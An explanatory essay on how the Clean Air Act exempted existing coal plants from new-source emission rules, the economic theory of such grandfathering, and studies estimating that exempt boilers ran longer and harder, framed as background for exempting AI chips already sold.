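# Exempting old coal plants from the Clean Air Act, and what it suggests about exempting AI chips already sold

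## What the Clean Air Act required of new plants and spared old ones

Congress passed the Clean Air Act, the main US federal law on air pollution, in its modern form in 1970 and amended it heavily in 1977 and 1990. The Act required coal-fired power plants to meet strict national emission limits if their construction began after a set date, but it mostly exempted plants that already existed. Lawyers and economists call it grandfathering when a new rule exempts what already exists. Grandfathering is the extreme case of vintage-differentiated regulation, in which a rule's strictness depends on when a unit was built. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) traces the word to Jim Crow-era voting laws, which let a man avoid new barriers to voting if his grandfather had been an eligible voter, a condition that white citizens generally met and Black citizens did not.

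Congress expected the exempt coal plants to close before long. Many of them ran for decades more, and economists have since tried to work out how much of that was due to the exemption. They suspect that old units stay in use longer, or run harder, than they would without the exemption, which they call the old-plant effect or new source bias. A government that required new AI chips to confirm their location would likewise have to decide what to do about the chips already sold.

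### Coal, sulfur and scrubbers

A coal plant burns coal in a boiler to make steam, which drives a turbine. The exhaust carries sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, fine particles and carbon dioxide. Sulfur dioxide matters most to this history because it was by far the most expensive of the regulated pollutants to remove. It aggravates asthma and bronchitis, contributes to acid rain and helps form fine particles in the air. In 1990, coal-fired generation produced about 70 percent of US sulfur dioxide emissions.

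How much a plant emits depends first on its fuel. Coal is usually between 0.5 and 5 percent sulfur. In *The Clean Air Act, the Electric Utilities, and the Coal Market*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, Thomasian (1982) estimated that a 500-megawatt plant with no emission controls would emit roughly 92,000 tons of sulfur dioxide a year if it burned high-sulfur coal, and about 7,700 tons if it burned low-sulfur coal.

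An owner can therefore cut emissions by buying cleaner coal or by installing a scrubber (a flue-gas desulfurization unit), which treats the exhaust between the boiler and the smokestack. A wet scrubber injects a liquid containing limestone or a similar material into the gas. The sulfur dioxide reacts with it to form a wet solid, which the plant sells or throws away. A dry scrubber uses a powder such as lime. The US Government Accountability Office's *Air Emissions and Electricity Generation at U.S. Power Plants* (2012) reports that wet scrubbers can remove 80 to 99 percent of the sulfur dioxide and dry scrubbers 70 to 95 percent.

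Scrubbers are expensive, though cost estimates vary a good deal. GAO cites an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimate of $269 million to $329 million for a typical 700-megawatt unit, or roughly $380 to $470 per kilowatt of capacity. An earlier EPA estimate, which Bialek and colleagues use, is $25 million to $150 million for a 100-megawatt boiler, or $250 to $1,500 per kilowatt, plus $0.8 million to $2 million a year to operate the scrubber. A scrubber also raises the fuel needed for each unit of electricity by around 2 percent, and its corrosive chemicals can shorten the boiler's life.

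### The limits on new plants

The 1970 Act required the EPA to write New Source Performance Standards (NSPS), which are federal emission limits for new and modified plants. Under the U.S. Code's *Standards of performance for new stationary sources*, these limits must reflect the best system of emission reduction already shown to work, taking cost into account. A "new source" is one whose construction or modification begins after the EPA proposes the standard, or after it publishes the standard if there was no earlier proposal. Every other source is an "existing source". Using the proposal date gives owners little chance to avoid the final rule by starting construction after they see the draft.

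The first standard for large boilers applied to those whose construction began after 17 August 1971, according to *Fossil-Fuel-Fired Steam Generators*, a guide from the Nebraska state regulator DWEE. It capped sulfur dioxide emissions at 1.2 pounds per million BTU of heat from the coal. (A BTU, or British thermal unit, is about the heat needed to warm a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit.) The standard covered boilers that could burn enough fuel to release more than 73 megawatts of heat, or 250 million BTU an hour. At the 33 percent efficiency that the federal rules use for such conversions, that much heat yields about 24 megawatts of electricity, so even quite small power plants fell under the standard.

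The 1971 limit let plant owners choose how to comply, and most chose low-sulfur coal. Producers of high-sulfur coal, many of them in the Midwest, worried that the rule could send their customers to western mines. Thomasian reports that this worry and a wish to promote control technology led to the stricter standards that followed the 1977 amendments.

The revised standards kept the cap of 1.2 pounds per million BTU and also required plants to remove a percentage of their sulfur dioxide. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standards of Performance for Electric Utility Steam Generating Units* (2015), a coal plant of that generation must generally remove 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide its fuel would otherwise give off, or 70 percent if its remaining emissions are below 0.6 pounds per million BTU. For example, under the 1971 rule an owner could burn, without controls, coal that gives off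 1 pound per million BTU. Under the revised rule, the owner must remove 70 percent, which lowers emissions to 0.3 pounds. If a dirtier coal would give off 6 pounds, the owner must remove 90 percent, which leaves 0.6 pounds. Both plants need a scrubber, but the one burning dirtier coal may emit twice as much.

The revised standards were designed to take away much of cleaner coal's advantage, since every new plant would have to scrub its emissions whichever coal it burned. Thomasian concluded that the standards in effect made scrubbers mandatory, and projected that pollution control at new coal plants would require $33.4 billion in capital spending by 2000, in 1980 dollars. Returning to the 1971 limit would have cut that to $14 billion.

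Utility boilers whose construction began on or before 18 September 1978 escaped the percentage requirement. Congress had asked for the revised standards by August 1978, but the EPA's *Electric Utility Steam Generating Units (Boilers)* dates the proposal to 19 September 1978 and the final rule to June 1979. The exemption depended on the proposal date, so the delay also exempted any boiler begun after the deadline but before the proposal. The size threshold stayed at 73 megawatts of heat, and the rule covers only boilers meant to sell more than 25 megawatts of electricity, and more than a third of their potential output, to the grid. The date and the heat threshold are still in force, according to *Applicability and designation of affected facility* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated text of its regulations.

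| Construction began | Federal sulfur dioxide standard (NSPS) for a large utility boiler | Usual way to comply |
|---|---|---|
| On or before 17 August 1971 | None | State limits only |
| 18 August 1971 to 18 September 1978 | 1.2 pounds per million BTU | Low-sulfur coal |
| After 18 September 1978 | 1.2 pounds per million BTU, plus removal of 70 to 90 percent | Scrubber |

The 1977 amendments also created New Source Review (NSR), a permit programme with its own cut-off of 7 August 1977. Before building a large plant, or making a major change to an old one, the owner must obtain a permit that sets emission limits for that site. The requirements vary with local air quality, as Potts explains in the law review article *Trading Grandfathered Air*. Where the air meets federal standards, the plant must use the best available control technology, and the permitting agency weighs cost in deciding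 what that is. In a non-attainment area, a county whose air fails a federal standard, the plant must reach the lowest achievable emissions rate, which the agency determines without weighing cost. The owner must also obtain offsets there, which are matching cuts in pollution from other sources. Neither kind of permit may be looser than the NSPS.

Permitting added delay and expense for new plants. Bialek and colleagues cite an average of 496 days to get a permit for a new coal boiler between 2002 and 2014, and a 2001 price of $6,000 or more for each annual ton of sulfur dioxide offsets. They use "New Source Review" to mean both the permits and the percentage-removal standard, as is common in this literature. This does little harm, since the two were introduced within about a year of each other and both applied to new plants.

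### What still bound the old plants

Exempt plants were still regulated through state plans. The Act directs the EPA to set national limits on the concentration of six common pollutants in outdoor air, including sulfur dioxide, and each state must have a plan for meeting them. States could set whatever limits they needed on existing plants. Some capped emissions per million BTU and others capped the sulfur content of the coal, and the limits could differ by county or even by boiler. These state limits were generally more lenient than the federal limits for new plants, though in some states they were costly to meet.

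Exempting one polluter can also shift part of the burden of cutting pollution to others. Legal Planet's *The Sting in the Tail of the Clean Air Act* (2026) points out that if one type of source pollutes more, the state has to make others pollute less to stay within the national standards.

In a panel discussion published as *Grandfathering Coal* (Revesz, Bumpers and colleagues, 2016), William Bumpers, a lawyer who represents power companies, argued that old plants were always accountable if they helped cause a breach of the air-quality standards, and that a major modification would end their exemption. Jack Lienke, a lawyer on the same panel, agreed about the law but disputed how well it worked. Many state plans set strict limits that went unenforced. When a state did sue, the court tended to extend the plant's deadline. Some owners built taller smokestacks, which lowered ground-level pollution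 nearby but sent the pollution into the next state. Congress added a provision against such cross-border pollution in 1977, but the EPA did not use it until 1996.

The section of the Clean Air Act that creates the NSPS also requires states to set standards for existing plants, but not for pollutants that the national air-quality standards already cover, such as sulfur dioxide.

GAO found that in 2010 about 26 percent of coal units that had started up by 1978 had sulfur dioxide controls, compared with 63 percent of newer units. The second figure may look low given that new plants were supposed to have scrubbers, but GAO sorted units by the year they began operating, while the rules go by the start of construction. Thomasian put the usual construction time for a power plant at eight to twelve years, so construction of many units that opened in the 1980s had probably begun before the 1978 cut-off.

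### Why Congress spared them

The first of three recurring arguments for the exemption is about cost. An engineer designing a new plant can leave room for a scrubber, while an old plant may need expensive rebuilding to fit one, so a standard that is worth its cost at a new plant may not be worth it at an old one. Bumpers added that requiring controls on every large source in 1970 would have applied to many plants that weren't contributing to local air pollution above the limit.

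Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, and Lienke address these arguments in The Regulatory Review's *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act*. They accept that retrofits can cost more, but argue that the advantage of leaving an old plant alone shrinks as its equipment wears out and pollution controls get cheaper. If they are right, the cost argument is a much better case for a long grace period than for an exemption with no end date.

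The second argument is that applying the new rules to old plants would have been unfair, because their owners had built them lawfully and could not have foreseen the change. Revesz and Lienke doubt that any investor can reasonably expect the law to stay the same. They note that nobody compensates a company when demand falls or a better technology appears, and they question why a change in regulation should be treated differently.

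Exempting existing plants is also easier politically, because they have owners and lobbyists, while plants that nobody has built yet have very few. An exemption softens the opposition of established companies and may even please them, since the new rule raises costs for future competitors. Bumpers thought that immediate controls on every major source would have been politically impossible in 1970. Revesz and Lienke cite the Clean Water Act of 1972 as a counterexample, since it set federal standards for existing polluters. It gave them five years to meet a fairly lax standard and another six to meet one almost as strict as the standard for new sources. The example shows that Congress could regulate existing industry in those years, but it does not quite show that enough members would have voted to regulate existing power plants, where controls would have been very expensive. Revesz and Lienke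 also suggest exempting each plant only until it was thirty years old, which might have been easier to pass.

### How long the old plants were supposed to last

The usual estimate of a coal plant's economic life at the time was thirty years, and many plants were already getting close to it. There seemed little reason to fight their owners over equipment that would soon be scrapped. At a hearing on the NSR provisions, Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee said that most of the 200 or so coal plants then more than twenty years old would be "phased out of operation in the next 5 to 20 years", or by about 1997 at the latest. Some of the Act's drafters also believed that the states would deal with the old plants in the meantime. Leon Billings, chief of staff to Senator Edmund Muskie, later told Revesz that Congress had not seen itself as giving the old plants a pass.

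Thomasian disagreed with Baker's timetable, and by 1982 was warning Congress that the cleaner plants would not outnumber the older, dirtier ones for another two or even three decades, and that much of the benefit of the new standards was therefore still far off.

Even that proved too optimistic. By 2012, three decades after the warning, more than three-quarters of the country's coal-fired capacity was over 30 years old, and nearly a fifth was over 50, according to The Regulatory Review. Bialek and colleagues looked in later records for the boilers that were running in 1977. All of them would have passed the age of 30 by 2007, so if Congress's assumption had held, none would have been left in 2018, but more than 40 percent were still operating.

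A figure like that doesn't show whether the exemption kept old boilers running longer or whether 30 years was always too low an estimate of how long boilers last. Answering that requires comparing exempt boilers with similar ones that had to comply. Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler*, the published version of the same study, and concluded that the exemption did make old boilers less likely to retire.

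## How an exemption changes the decision to replace an old plant

The old-plant effect is how much later a plant retires under the exemption than it would have under some other policy. *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006) defines it for power plants as a unit's actual age at retirement minus the age at which it would have retired without the new-source standards. Nobody can observe the second age, so economists have to estimate it, for example by comparing places where a replacement plant would need expensive controls with places where it would need cheaper ones.

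An exemption's effect on replacement depends on the policy it is compared with. The literature uses both no rule, where neither new nor old plants need controls, and a uniform rule, where every plant needs the same controls. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, argue that exempt plants have an incentive to operate longer than they would with no environmental regulation. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, mostly compares rules that are more lenient on old plants with an equivalent uniform rule, and finds that the lenient rules slow replacement and make each unit of pollution control more expensive. He adds that under some conditions they can leave more pollution than no rule would.

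A legislature that has already decided to regulate new plants, and is only choosing whether to exempt the old ones, needs to compare the exemption with a uniform rule. Judging whether the whole law did more good than harm requires comparing it with no rule.

### When it pays to replace a plant

The owner of an old plant has already paid to build it, so the decision to keep or replace it depends on future costs. The old plant needs fuel, labour and repairs, and these running costs tend to rise with age. A new plant has running costs too, but the owner must also recover the cost of building it. Replacement therefore saves money once the old plant's running cost exceeds the full cost of a new one.

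Stavins derives the condition from a simple model of a firm that buys a machine, wears it out and buys another. A machine costs M and earns net revenue of NR a year before maintenance. Maintenance costs C(t) at age t and rises as the machine gets older. The interest rate is r. A firm buys a machine if NR − C(t), discounted and added up over the machine's life, at least covers M. It then chooses the retirement age T that maximises Π, the present value of profits from the whole series of machines, which gives:

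NR − C(T) = rΠ

The left side is what the firm would earn by keeping the machine a little longer. The right side is the interest it would lose by postponing the profits from all later machines. In a competitive market, firms keep adding machines until the last one just covers its cost. Π is then zero, and each machine runs until its maintenance costs equal its net revenue.

If a rule requires pollution controls only on new machines, M rises. Firms delay buying until short supply has raised prices, and therefore NR, enough to cover the extra cost. Old machines also earn the higher revenue, though their owners have not paid for controls, so the machines are older by the time maintenance cancels out their revenue. An owner who replaces an old machine loses the exemption, and *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy* (Heutel, 2010) includes that loss in a fuller model of the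 decision.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. An old plant costs $30 per megawatt-hour (MWh) to run, and that cost rises by $1 a year. A new plant has a full cost of $45 per MWh. Pollution controls would add $10 per MWh at a new plant and $8 at the old one.

| Policy (invented figures, dollars per MWh) | Old plant's running cost after t years | Full cost of a new plant | Replacement after |
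|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 30 + t | 45 | 15 years |
| Controls on new plants only | 30 + t | 55 | 25 years |
| Controls on every plant | 38 + t | 55 | 17 years |

The exemption keeps the old plant open ten years longer than it would stay open with no rule, and eight years longer than it would under a uniform rule. The ten years come from dividing the cost of controls at a new plant ($10) by the yearly rise in the old plant's running cost ($1). The eight years come from dividing the cost of controls at the old plant ($8) by the same $1.

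Whether the exemption has a bigger effect compared with a uniform rule or with no rule therefore depends on whether controls cost more at the old plant or the new one. *What's Old Is New* (Hsu 2006) estimates that controls add about 25 percent to the construction cost of a 600-megawatt coal plant, raising it from roughly $600 million to $750 million, and that fitting them to an existing plant almost certainly costs more. If the old plant's controls cost $12 in the example instead of $8, a uniform rule would bring replacement forward to year 13. The exemption would then delay replacement by twelve years compared with a uniform rule, and still by ten compared with no rule.

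The $10 for new plants is a little above actual estimates. Bushnell and Wolfram cite a study done for the EPA that estimated the cost of compliance for a new coal boiler at $7.30 to $9.80 per MWh in areas with acceptable air, most of it for the scrubber.

How fast plants age matters just as much. If the old plant's running cost rose by only 50 cents a year, the same $10 would delay replacement by twenty years. Stavins therefore expects the most trouble with equipment that wears out and becomes obsolete slowly, such as power plants and buildings. Progress in new plants shortens the delay. If the old plant's running cost rose by $1 a year and new plants also became $1 cheaper each year, the gap between them would close twice as fast as with aging alone, and the exemption would delay replacement by only five years compared with no rule.

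The example assumes that the owner of the old plant can stop paying for its controls by closing it, but much of a scrubber's cost comes at the start. If the whole cost were for construction, an owner who had already paid it would ignore it when deciding when to close, and would run the plant until year 25, as long as an exempt owner would. A uniform rule would then cause closures mainly when it took effect, as the owners of worn-out plants chose to close them instead of paying for controls. Hsu similarly argues that owners who install controls have expensive equipment to protect, which gives them another reason to keep their plants running.

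The example also assumes that a new coal plant replaces the old one, but gas plants don't need scrubbers. If a new gas plant had a full cost of $48, the exempt coal plant would close in year 18, so the exemption would add three years rather than ten compared with no rule. It would still add eight years compared with a uniform rule, because that difference depends only on the cost of controls at the old plant. Bushnell and Wolfram report that nearly all the fossil-fuel plants built from 1998 onwards burned gas, so by then the cost of scrubbers at new coal plants probably had much less influence on when old ones closed.

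### How many hours the old plant runs

An exemption can also make an old plant run more hours, even when its owner isn't considering closing it. A company with several plants normally turns on the ones with the lowest running costs first, ignoring construction costs because it has already paid them. A scrubber is expensive to operate as well as to build, so requiring one at new plants can move them behind exempt old plants in that order.

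Suppose running costs make up $28 of the new plant's $45 and $4 of the $10 for controls. Without any rule, the new plant costs $28 to run and the old one costs $30, so on a night when the company needs only one of them, it runs the new one. If only new plants must have controls, the new plant costs $32 to run, so the company runs the old one instead and leaves the new plant and its scrubber idle.

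In this example the reversal lasts only two years, because by then the old plant also costs $32 to run. It would last longer if the plant aged more slowly or the scrubber cost more to operate. Stavins describes the same incentive after the 1977 amendments, when new coal plants with scrubbers cost more to operate than many older plants without them. Researchers could not detect this effect from retirement dates alone, since the old plant might close in the same year either way.

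### The same argument about cars

The economist Howard Gruenspecht made an early version of this argument about cars in 1981 and 1982. When US emission standards tighten, they apply to new models, while older cars only have to meet the standard for their model year. In the model that Stavins takes from this work, the owner of a broken-down car scraps it if the repair would cost more than it would add to the car's value. Suppose a car would be worth $2,000 in working order and $300 as scrap, and needs an $1,800 repair (these figures are invented). The repair adds only $1,700, so the owner scraps the car. If tighter standards make new cars more expensive, some buyers choose used cars instead, which raises used-car prices. Once the repaired car would sell for $2,200, the repair adds $1,900, so the owner repairs the car.

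Gruenspecht estimated how strongly new-car sales and scrapping respond to prices, and combined this with an estimate of how much the 1981 standards for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides added to the cost of a car. From these, he calculated that the standards reduced new-car sales by 2 to 5 percent over the first five years. Carbon monoxide emissions were about 1 percent higher over the first four years than they would otherwise have been, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2 percent higher, while nitrogen oxide emissions fell throughout. By 1990, carbon monoxide emissions were 4.5 percent below the baseline and hydrocarbon emissions 15 percent below. These results come from a model, not from measurements of the air, but they show that a stricter standard for new equipment can raise emissions for a few years even when old equipment wears out fairly quickly.

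Gruenspecht also considered paying $250 to anyone who scrapped a 15-year-old car, and found that this would have done more for the environment than the existing standards. Unlike the standards, the payment would have given owners a reason to retire the dirtiest cars.

In 2001 Gruenspecht applied the argument to a former California requirement that manufacturers include zero-emission cars in their 1998 sales. Manufacturers would have spread the cost over their other models, and he estimated that new-car purchases would have fallen by 2 to 3 percent. The extra pollution from the older cars that people kept would have outweighed the benefit of the clean ones.

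Stavins reviewed this work alongside studies of power plants in a paper later published as *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2006). He expects exemptions to do the most harm where equipment lasts a long time, newer versions are much cleaner, and old equipment gets dirtier with age. With cars, the rise in emissions ended fairly soon, but a coal plant can outlast several cars, so a temporary rise could last for decades.

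### When an exemption is worth having

Exempting old equipment can still make sense. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, compares the cost of bringing an existing business up to the new standard with the extra harm this would prevent. In one of his examples, a firm has a safety device that leaves a 7 percent risk of an accident costing $700,000. A better device would cost $20,000 and cut the risk to 5 percent. Switching would prevent only $14,000 of expected harm, so the firm should keep the old device, even though a firm with neither device should buy the better one.

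If the accident would cost $900,000, the best device for a new firm costs $22,000 and cuts the risk to 4 percent. Switching now would prevent $27,000 of expected harm, which is more than the device costs, so the existing firm should switch. But if fitting the device into an existing building costs another $8,000, the total of $30,000 exceeds the harm prevented, and an exemption is again the better policy.

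Shavell thinks this reasoning supports some exemption for power plants, partly because their existing equipment already reduces pollution and new controls would only add to that. This is true of a plant with an older scrubber, but most of the older coal units in GAO's count had no sulfur dioxide controls even in 2010. Shavell points out that a first scrubber has the same full benefit at an old factory with no controls as at a new one, so only the extra cost of retrofitting can justify treating the two differently. The case for exempting most coal plants on his grounds therefore depends heavily on how much more it costs to retrofit a scrubber than to include one in a new plant.

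A short remaining life can also justify an exemption. A scrubber has a large fixed cost, and Bushnell and Wolfram note that an older unit has fewer years over which to spread it. Imagine a scrubber that costs $100 million and prevents $12 million of harm a year. Ignoring interest, the harm it prevents adds up to its cost in a little over eight years, so it is worth installing at a plant with 25 years left but not at one with five.

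This was probably the best argument available to Congress, which expected the old plants to close soon. But the exemption itself lengthens a plant's remaining life. In the replacement example, a plant in year 10 has five years left if there is no rule, and fifteen if only new plants need controls. If a regulator waives the scrubber because it expects the plant to run for five more years, the plant will instead run for fifteen without controls. Over those fifteen years, the scrubber would have prevented $180 million of harm.

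Shavell concludes that leaving the coal-plant exemption without a time limit was a mistake. Like Revesz and Lienke, he points to ageing equipment and progress in pollution controls, and he adds that the known harm from coal has grown with the evidence on climate change. He would either limit how long the exemption lasts or make owners show why it should continue.

### Whether owners deserve protection from new laws

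An exemption is one kind of transition relief, which is anything a government does to soften a change in the law for people who invested under the old one. A government can also pay compensation or delay the new rule. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, Kaplow (1986) argued that the risk of a new law is much like any other business risk, and that markets generally handle it more efficiently than government relief does. Investors can buy insurance or spread their money over many companies.

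In *Transition Policy* (2003), Kaplow puts more weight on what owners do before the law changes. Owners have a reason to avoid building something that will later prove harmful if they expect to bear the cost of future pollution rules, and much less reason if they expect an exemption. Hsu likewise thinks society may be better off if the prospect of new rules discourages some investment in polluting plants.

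Kaplow also ranks compensation above exemption, because compensation covers owners' losses and still lets the government stop the harmful activity, whereas an exemption allows it to continue. An exemption can also turn the owner's loss into a gain by holding back new competitors. In the replacement example, new plants need a price of $55 instead of $45 to enter the market, and the exempt owner receives the extra $10 without paying for any controls.

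Kaplow considers a general delay worse than an exemption that gives the same amount of relief, because a delay also lets new investors escape the rule. He treats a delay for old plants alone as a mixture of the two, so his ranking is not an argument against a time limit like the one Shavell suggests.

Shavell replies that the argument against relief works for taxes and liability, where a business pays for the harm it causes and chooses its own precautions. If every plant paid for each ton it emitted, an owner facing a very expensive retrofit would pay the charge, an owner facing a cheap one would install the controls, and neither would need an exemption. But under a regulatory standard, the government tells the business what to install, so the business could not have chosen something better in advance, and making it switch later may waste money.

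This reply is weaker than it seems when applied to coal plants. Owners who began construction before the first federal standard of 1971 had considerable freedom to choose a design and fuel, and could have left room for a scrubber. Shavell also assumes that the government grants an exemption only where compliance would cost more than it is worth. Congress did not check whether this was true of each plant, and it set no date for revisiting the question.

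The two also differ over insurance. *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change* (Shavell 2014) argues that insurance against new laws is largely unavailable because a new law causes losses to many policyholders at once. In Shavell's model, new standards should therefore be somewhat weaker than would otherwise be ideal. This supports weaker requirements for old plants, but it is hard to see how it supports exempting them entirely for as long as they run. Kaplow also points out that large companies can spread the risk among many shareholders without insurance.

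Some of the disagreement has faded. Kaplow wrote in 2003 that readers had sometimes missed the qualifications in his 1986 article, and that some of its statements partly reflected his exuberance or carelessness. He offered a framework for weighing relief case by case. He remained doubtful about using relief to win political support, since it can win over opponents of bad reforms as easily as opponents of good ones. Interest groups also have more reason to lobby for special treatment in the first place if they expect protection later.

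On fairness, Hsu observes that a regulator cannot easily tell an owner who honestly expected stable rules from one who rushed to build before the rules changed. An exemption also does not help a company that had planned a plant but not yet started building it. Nash and Revesz conclude that fairness cannot justify exemptions unless they are significantly limited.

### Utilities with regulated prices

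The replacement model describes companies that profit by keeping costs down. For most of the twentieth century, however, regulators set the prices that US electric utilities could charge. Under this system, called cost-of-service regulation, prices are meant to cover a utility's costs plus a fair return on its invested capital. A utility that builds a new plant with a scrubber can recover the cost from its customers, so it may have no reason to keep the old plant. Bushnell and Wolfram accept that the exemption might not affect retirement if prices adjusted immediately and the permitted return exactly matched the utility's cost of capital.

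They give two reasons to think that it did. First, prices changed only after a formal proceeding called a rate case, and a utility's revenue stayed roughly constant between rate cases. The utility kept any money it saved in the meantime, so it had a reason to meet demand as cheaply as possible, and expensive controls on a new plant made keeping the old one more attractive. Second, rate cases became less frequent in the 1990s as states began to restructure their electricity markets.

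Their other reply is that regulators allegedly set the permitted return too low, especially in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Utilities would then lose money on every dollar of new investment, and a scrubber requirement increased the amount they had to invest. This reply is weaker because it depends on how generous the regulators were. Where the permitted return was higher than the cost of capital, a more expensive plant would have been more profitable, and utilities would have been more eager to build.

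Hsu notes that a state commission could also refuse to let a utility pass on the cost of its pollution controls. The objection applies least to generators that sell at market prices. Stavins expected the old-plant effect to grow as states deregulated, because owners would then bear more of the compliance costs themselves.

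## Whether exempt coal plants ran longer and harder

Exempt coal boilers were 2.4 percentage points less likely to retire in a given year than they would have been under the new-source rules, and they ran about 1,150 hours more, or 48 extra days. These are the main findings of the 2025 version of a study by Bialek and colleagues, which compared exempt boilers directly with boilers that had to comply. Their 2022 working paper put the effects at 1.5 percentage points and 787 hours. Both effects have the same direction in the two versions, but the estimated cost of the extra pollution fell from as much as $65 billion a year in the 2022 version to at most $2.5 billion in the 2025 version.

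### How the study compares boilers

The working paper uses records that power plants file with the Energy Information Administration, the federal statistics agency for energy. The records cover 1,238 coal boilers at 429 plants from 1985 to 2017, 542 of which retired in that period. Data on hours of operation come from the EPA's smokestack monitoring, which starts in 1995 and covers units above 25 megawatts.

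No federal dataset reliably records which boilers were exempt. The exemption depends on when construction began, but the records give the year a boiler started operating. The researchers assumed that any large utility boiler that started operating after 1988 had to comply. For those that started between 1981 and 1988, they looked up the construction dates, sometimes by contacting the plants. Commercial and industrial boilers had later cut-off dates, 1984 or 1989 depending on their size, so an industrial boiler begun in 1982 could be exempt when a large utility boiler begun that year was not.

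Bialek and colleagues also compiled the sulfur dioxide limits that each state set for existing plants, because an exempt boiler in a strict state had less of an advantage. They left out California, Ohio, Maine and Pennsylvania because matching limits to plants there was too difficult. The omission matters because Ohio and Pennsylvania have both been big coal-burning states.

They then estimated a regression equation, which in simplified form is:

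Y = b₁E + b₂(E × N) + b₃(E × L) + b₄(E × S) + controls

The outcome Y is either whether the boiler survives into the next year, how many hours it runs, or how much sulfur dioxide it emits per hour. E is 1 if the boiler began as exempt and 0 otherwise. N is 1 if its county is a non-attainment area. L measures how strict its state limit or New Source Performance Standard is, and S is its size. The coefficient b₁ gives the effect of the exemption on a very small boiler with no other sulfur limit in a county with acceptable air, and the next three coefficients show how that effect changes with N, L and S. The 1.5 points and 787 hours are averages over all the boilers in the preferred sample.

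The controls include the boiler's age, the price of sulfur dioxide permits, growth in electricity demand, and competition from gas plants. The equation also accounts for lasting differences between states and between types of owner, and for nationwide changes in a given year.

The sulfur content of a boiler's coal depends partly on the owner's plans. An owner who expects to close a boiler soon may buy cleaner coal instead of paying for a scrubber. The researchers therefore predicted the sulfur content of each boiler's coal from the coal available nearby, which the owner cannot change.

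### What a small yearly difference adds up to

The published version describes the 2.4-point drop as a 60 percent reduction, which implies a retirement rate of 4.0 percent a year without the exemption and 1.6 percent with it. The second rate is close to the 1.5 percent in the working paper's data, which cover mostly exempt boilers and include 542 retirements in 35,297 boiler-years (a boiler-year is one boiler observed for one year). So the 60 percent is probably a reduction from the rate at which exempt boilers would have retired without the exemption.

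The estimated effect grew between the two versions when both are measured against the retirement rate without the exemption. The working paper described its smaller effect, 1.5 percentage points, as an 84 percent reduction, but the researchers calculated that figure by dividing by the average retirement rate in the sample, which must have been about 1.8 percent. If exempt boilers retired at roughly that rate, they would have retired at 3.3 percent without the exemption, and the reduction was about 45 percent.

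Yearly differences of this size add up. If 4.0 percent of the remaining boilers retire each year, 44 percent of the original group is left after 20 years (0.96 to the 20th power). At 1.6 percent a year, 72 percent is left.

| Estimate | Retirement rate per year | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years | Left after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 version, exempt | 1.6% | 85% | 72% | 62% |
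| 2025 version, not exempt | 4.0% | 66% | 44% | 29% |
| 2022 version, exempt | 1.8% | 83% | 70% | 58% |
| 2022 version, not exempt | 3.3% | 71% | 51% | 37% |

The table assumes a constant retirement rate, which is unrealistic because boilers are more likely to close as they age. It also depends on reading the 60 percent correctly. If 4.0 percent were the sample average instead, exempt boilers would retire at about 4.0 percent a year, compared with 6.4 percent without the exemption. After 20 years, 44 percent would be left instead of 27 percent.

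Exempt boilers in the working paper ran an average of 6,072 hours a year. If the exemption caused 1,150 of those hours, the boilers ran almost a quarter more than they would have without it.

### Separating the exemption from age

In simple averages, however, exempt boilers ran about 1,000 fewer hours a year than boilers that had to comply, which ran 7,104. By the end of the period, 51 percent of the exempt boilers had retired, compared with 14 percent of the others.

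This is not surprising, because the exempt boilers were much older, averaging 37 years in the data compared with 12 for the others, and were about half the size. Old, small boilers tend to run less and close sooner whatever the rules are. The study's conclusion therefore depends on how well the regression separates the effect of the exemption from that of age.

Comparing exempt and regulated boilers of the same vintage is difficult because the exemption depends on a date. The average exempt boiler opened in 1963 and the average regulated one in 1993, so few vintages include both. The overlap comes mostly from the different cut-offs for industrial boilers and from construction times, which meant that exempt and regulated boilers both opened during the 1980s.

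One pattern in the raw data does suggest an old-plant effect. Bialek and colleagues grouped boilers by the decade in which they opened and calculated the share of each group still running in 2014. The share rose with each younger group up to the boilers that opened between 1973 and 1982, then fell slightly for those that opened between 1983 and 1992, most of which had to comply. Normally a younger group would have a larger share still running, especially if boilers were also getting better.

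The effects shrank a lot when the researchers ran a stricter test that compared only boilers built around the same time, the 416 that opened between 1972 and 1994. The simplest regression leaves out the terms for location, size and other limits. In that regression, exempt boilers ran 833 more hours in the full sample but 45 fewer in the restricted sample, and the 45-hour difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. With those terms included, the extra hours for the smallest boilers with no other sulfur limit fell from 2,531 to 1,118. The difference in emissions per hour almost disappeared.

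Bialek and colleagues suggest that this shrinkage may be due to mistakes in classifying boilers, which matter more close to the cut-off. That is plausible, since the construction dates of those boilers are the hardest to establish. But the same shrinkage would occur if the full-sample results partly reflected other differences between boilers from the 1950s and the 1990s, and this test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

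The researchers could not run the test for retirement because too few boilers of those vintages had closed. Even in the full sample, only about 27 of the 192 regulated boilers (14 percent) retired, so the estimate of how much the exemption delayed closure rests on fairly few closures in that group.

They also checked retirement by counting every boiler that opened after the rules arrived as regulated, even if its construction had started earlier. For a very small boiler with no other limits, the reduction in the yearly chance of retirement shrank from 3.2 percentage points to 1.2. It was still statistically significant, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on getting each construction date right, though its size does.

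The authors argue that any remaining bias probably makes their estimates too low, because coal boilers became more efficient over time, which should have helped the newer, regulated boilers survive. Bias could also make the estimates too high. The data begin in 1985, after many of the weaker boilers from the 1940s and 1950s had already closed. The exempt boilers still running may have been unusually sturdy, while nearly all the regulated boilers entered the data when they were new.

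Owners could also have distorted the comparison by rushing to start construction before the cut-off. They had little time to do so, since coal boilers take years to plan and only 13 months passed between the amendments of August 1977 and the utility cut-off of September 1978. The researchers couldn't check whether owners had rushed, because they lacked a full set of construction dates.

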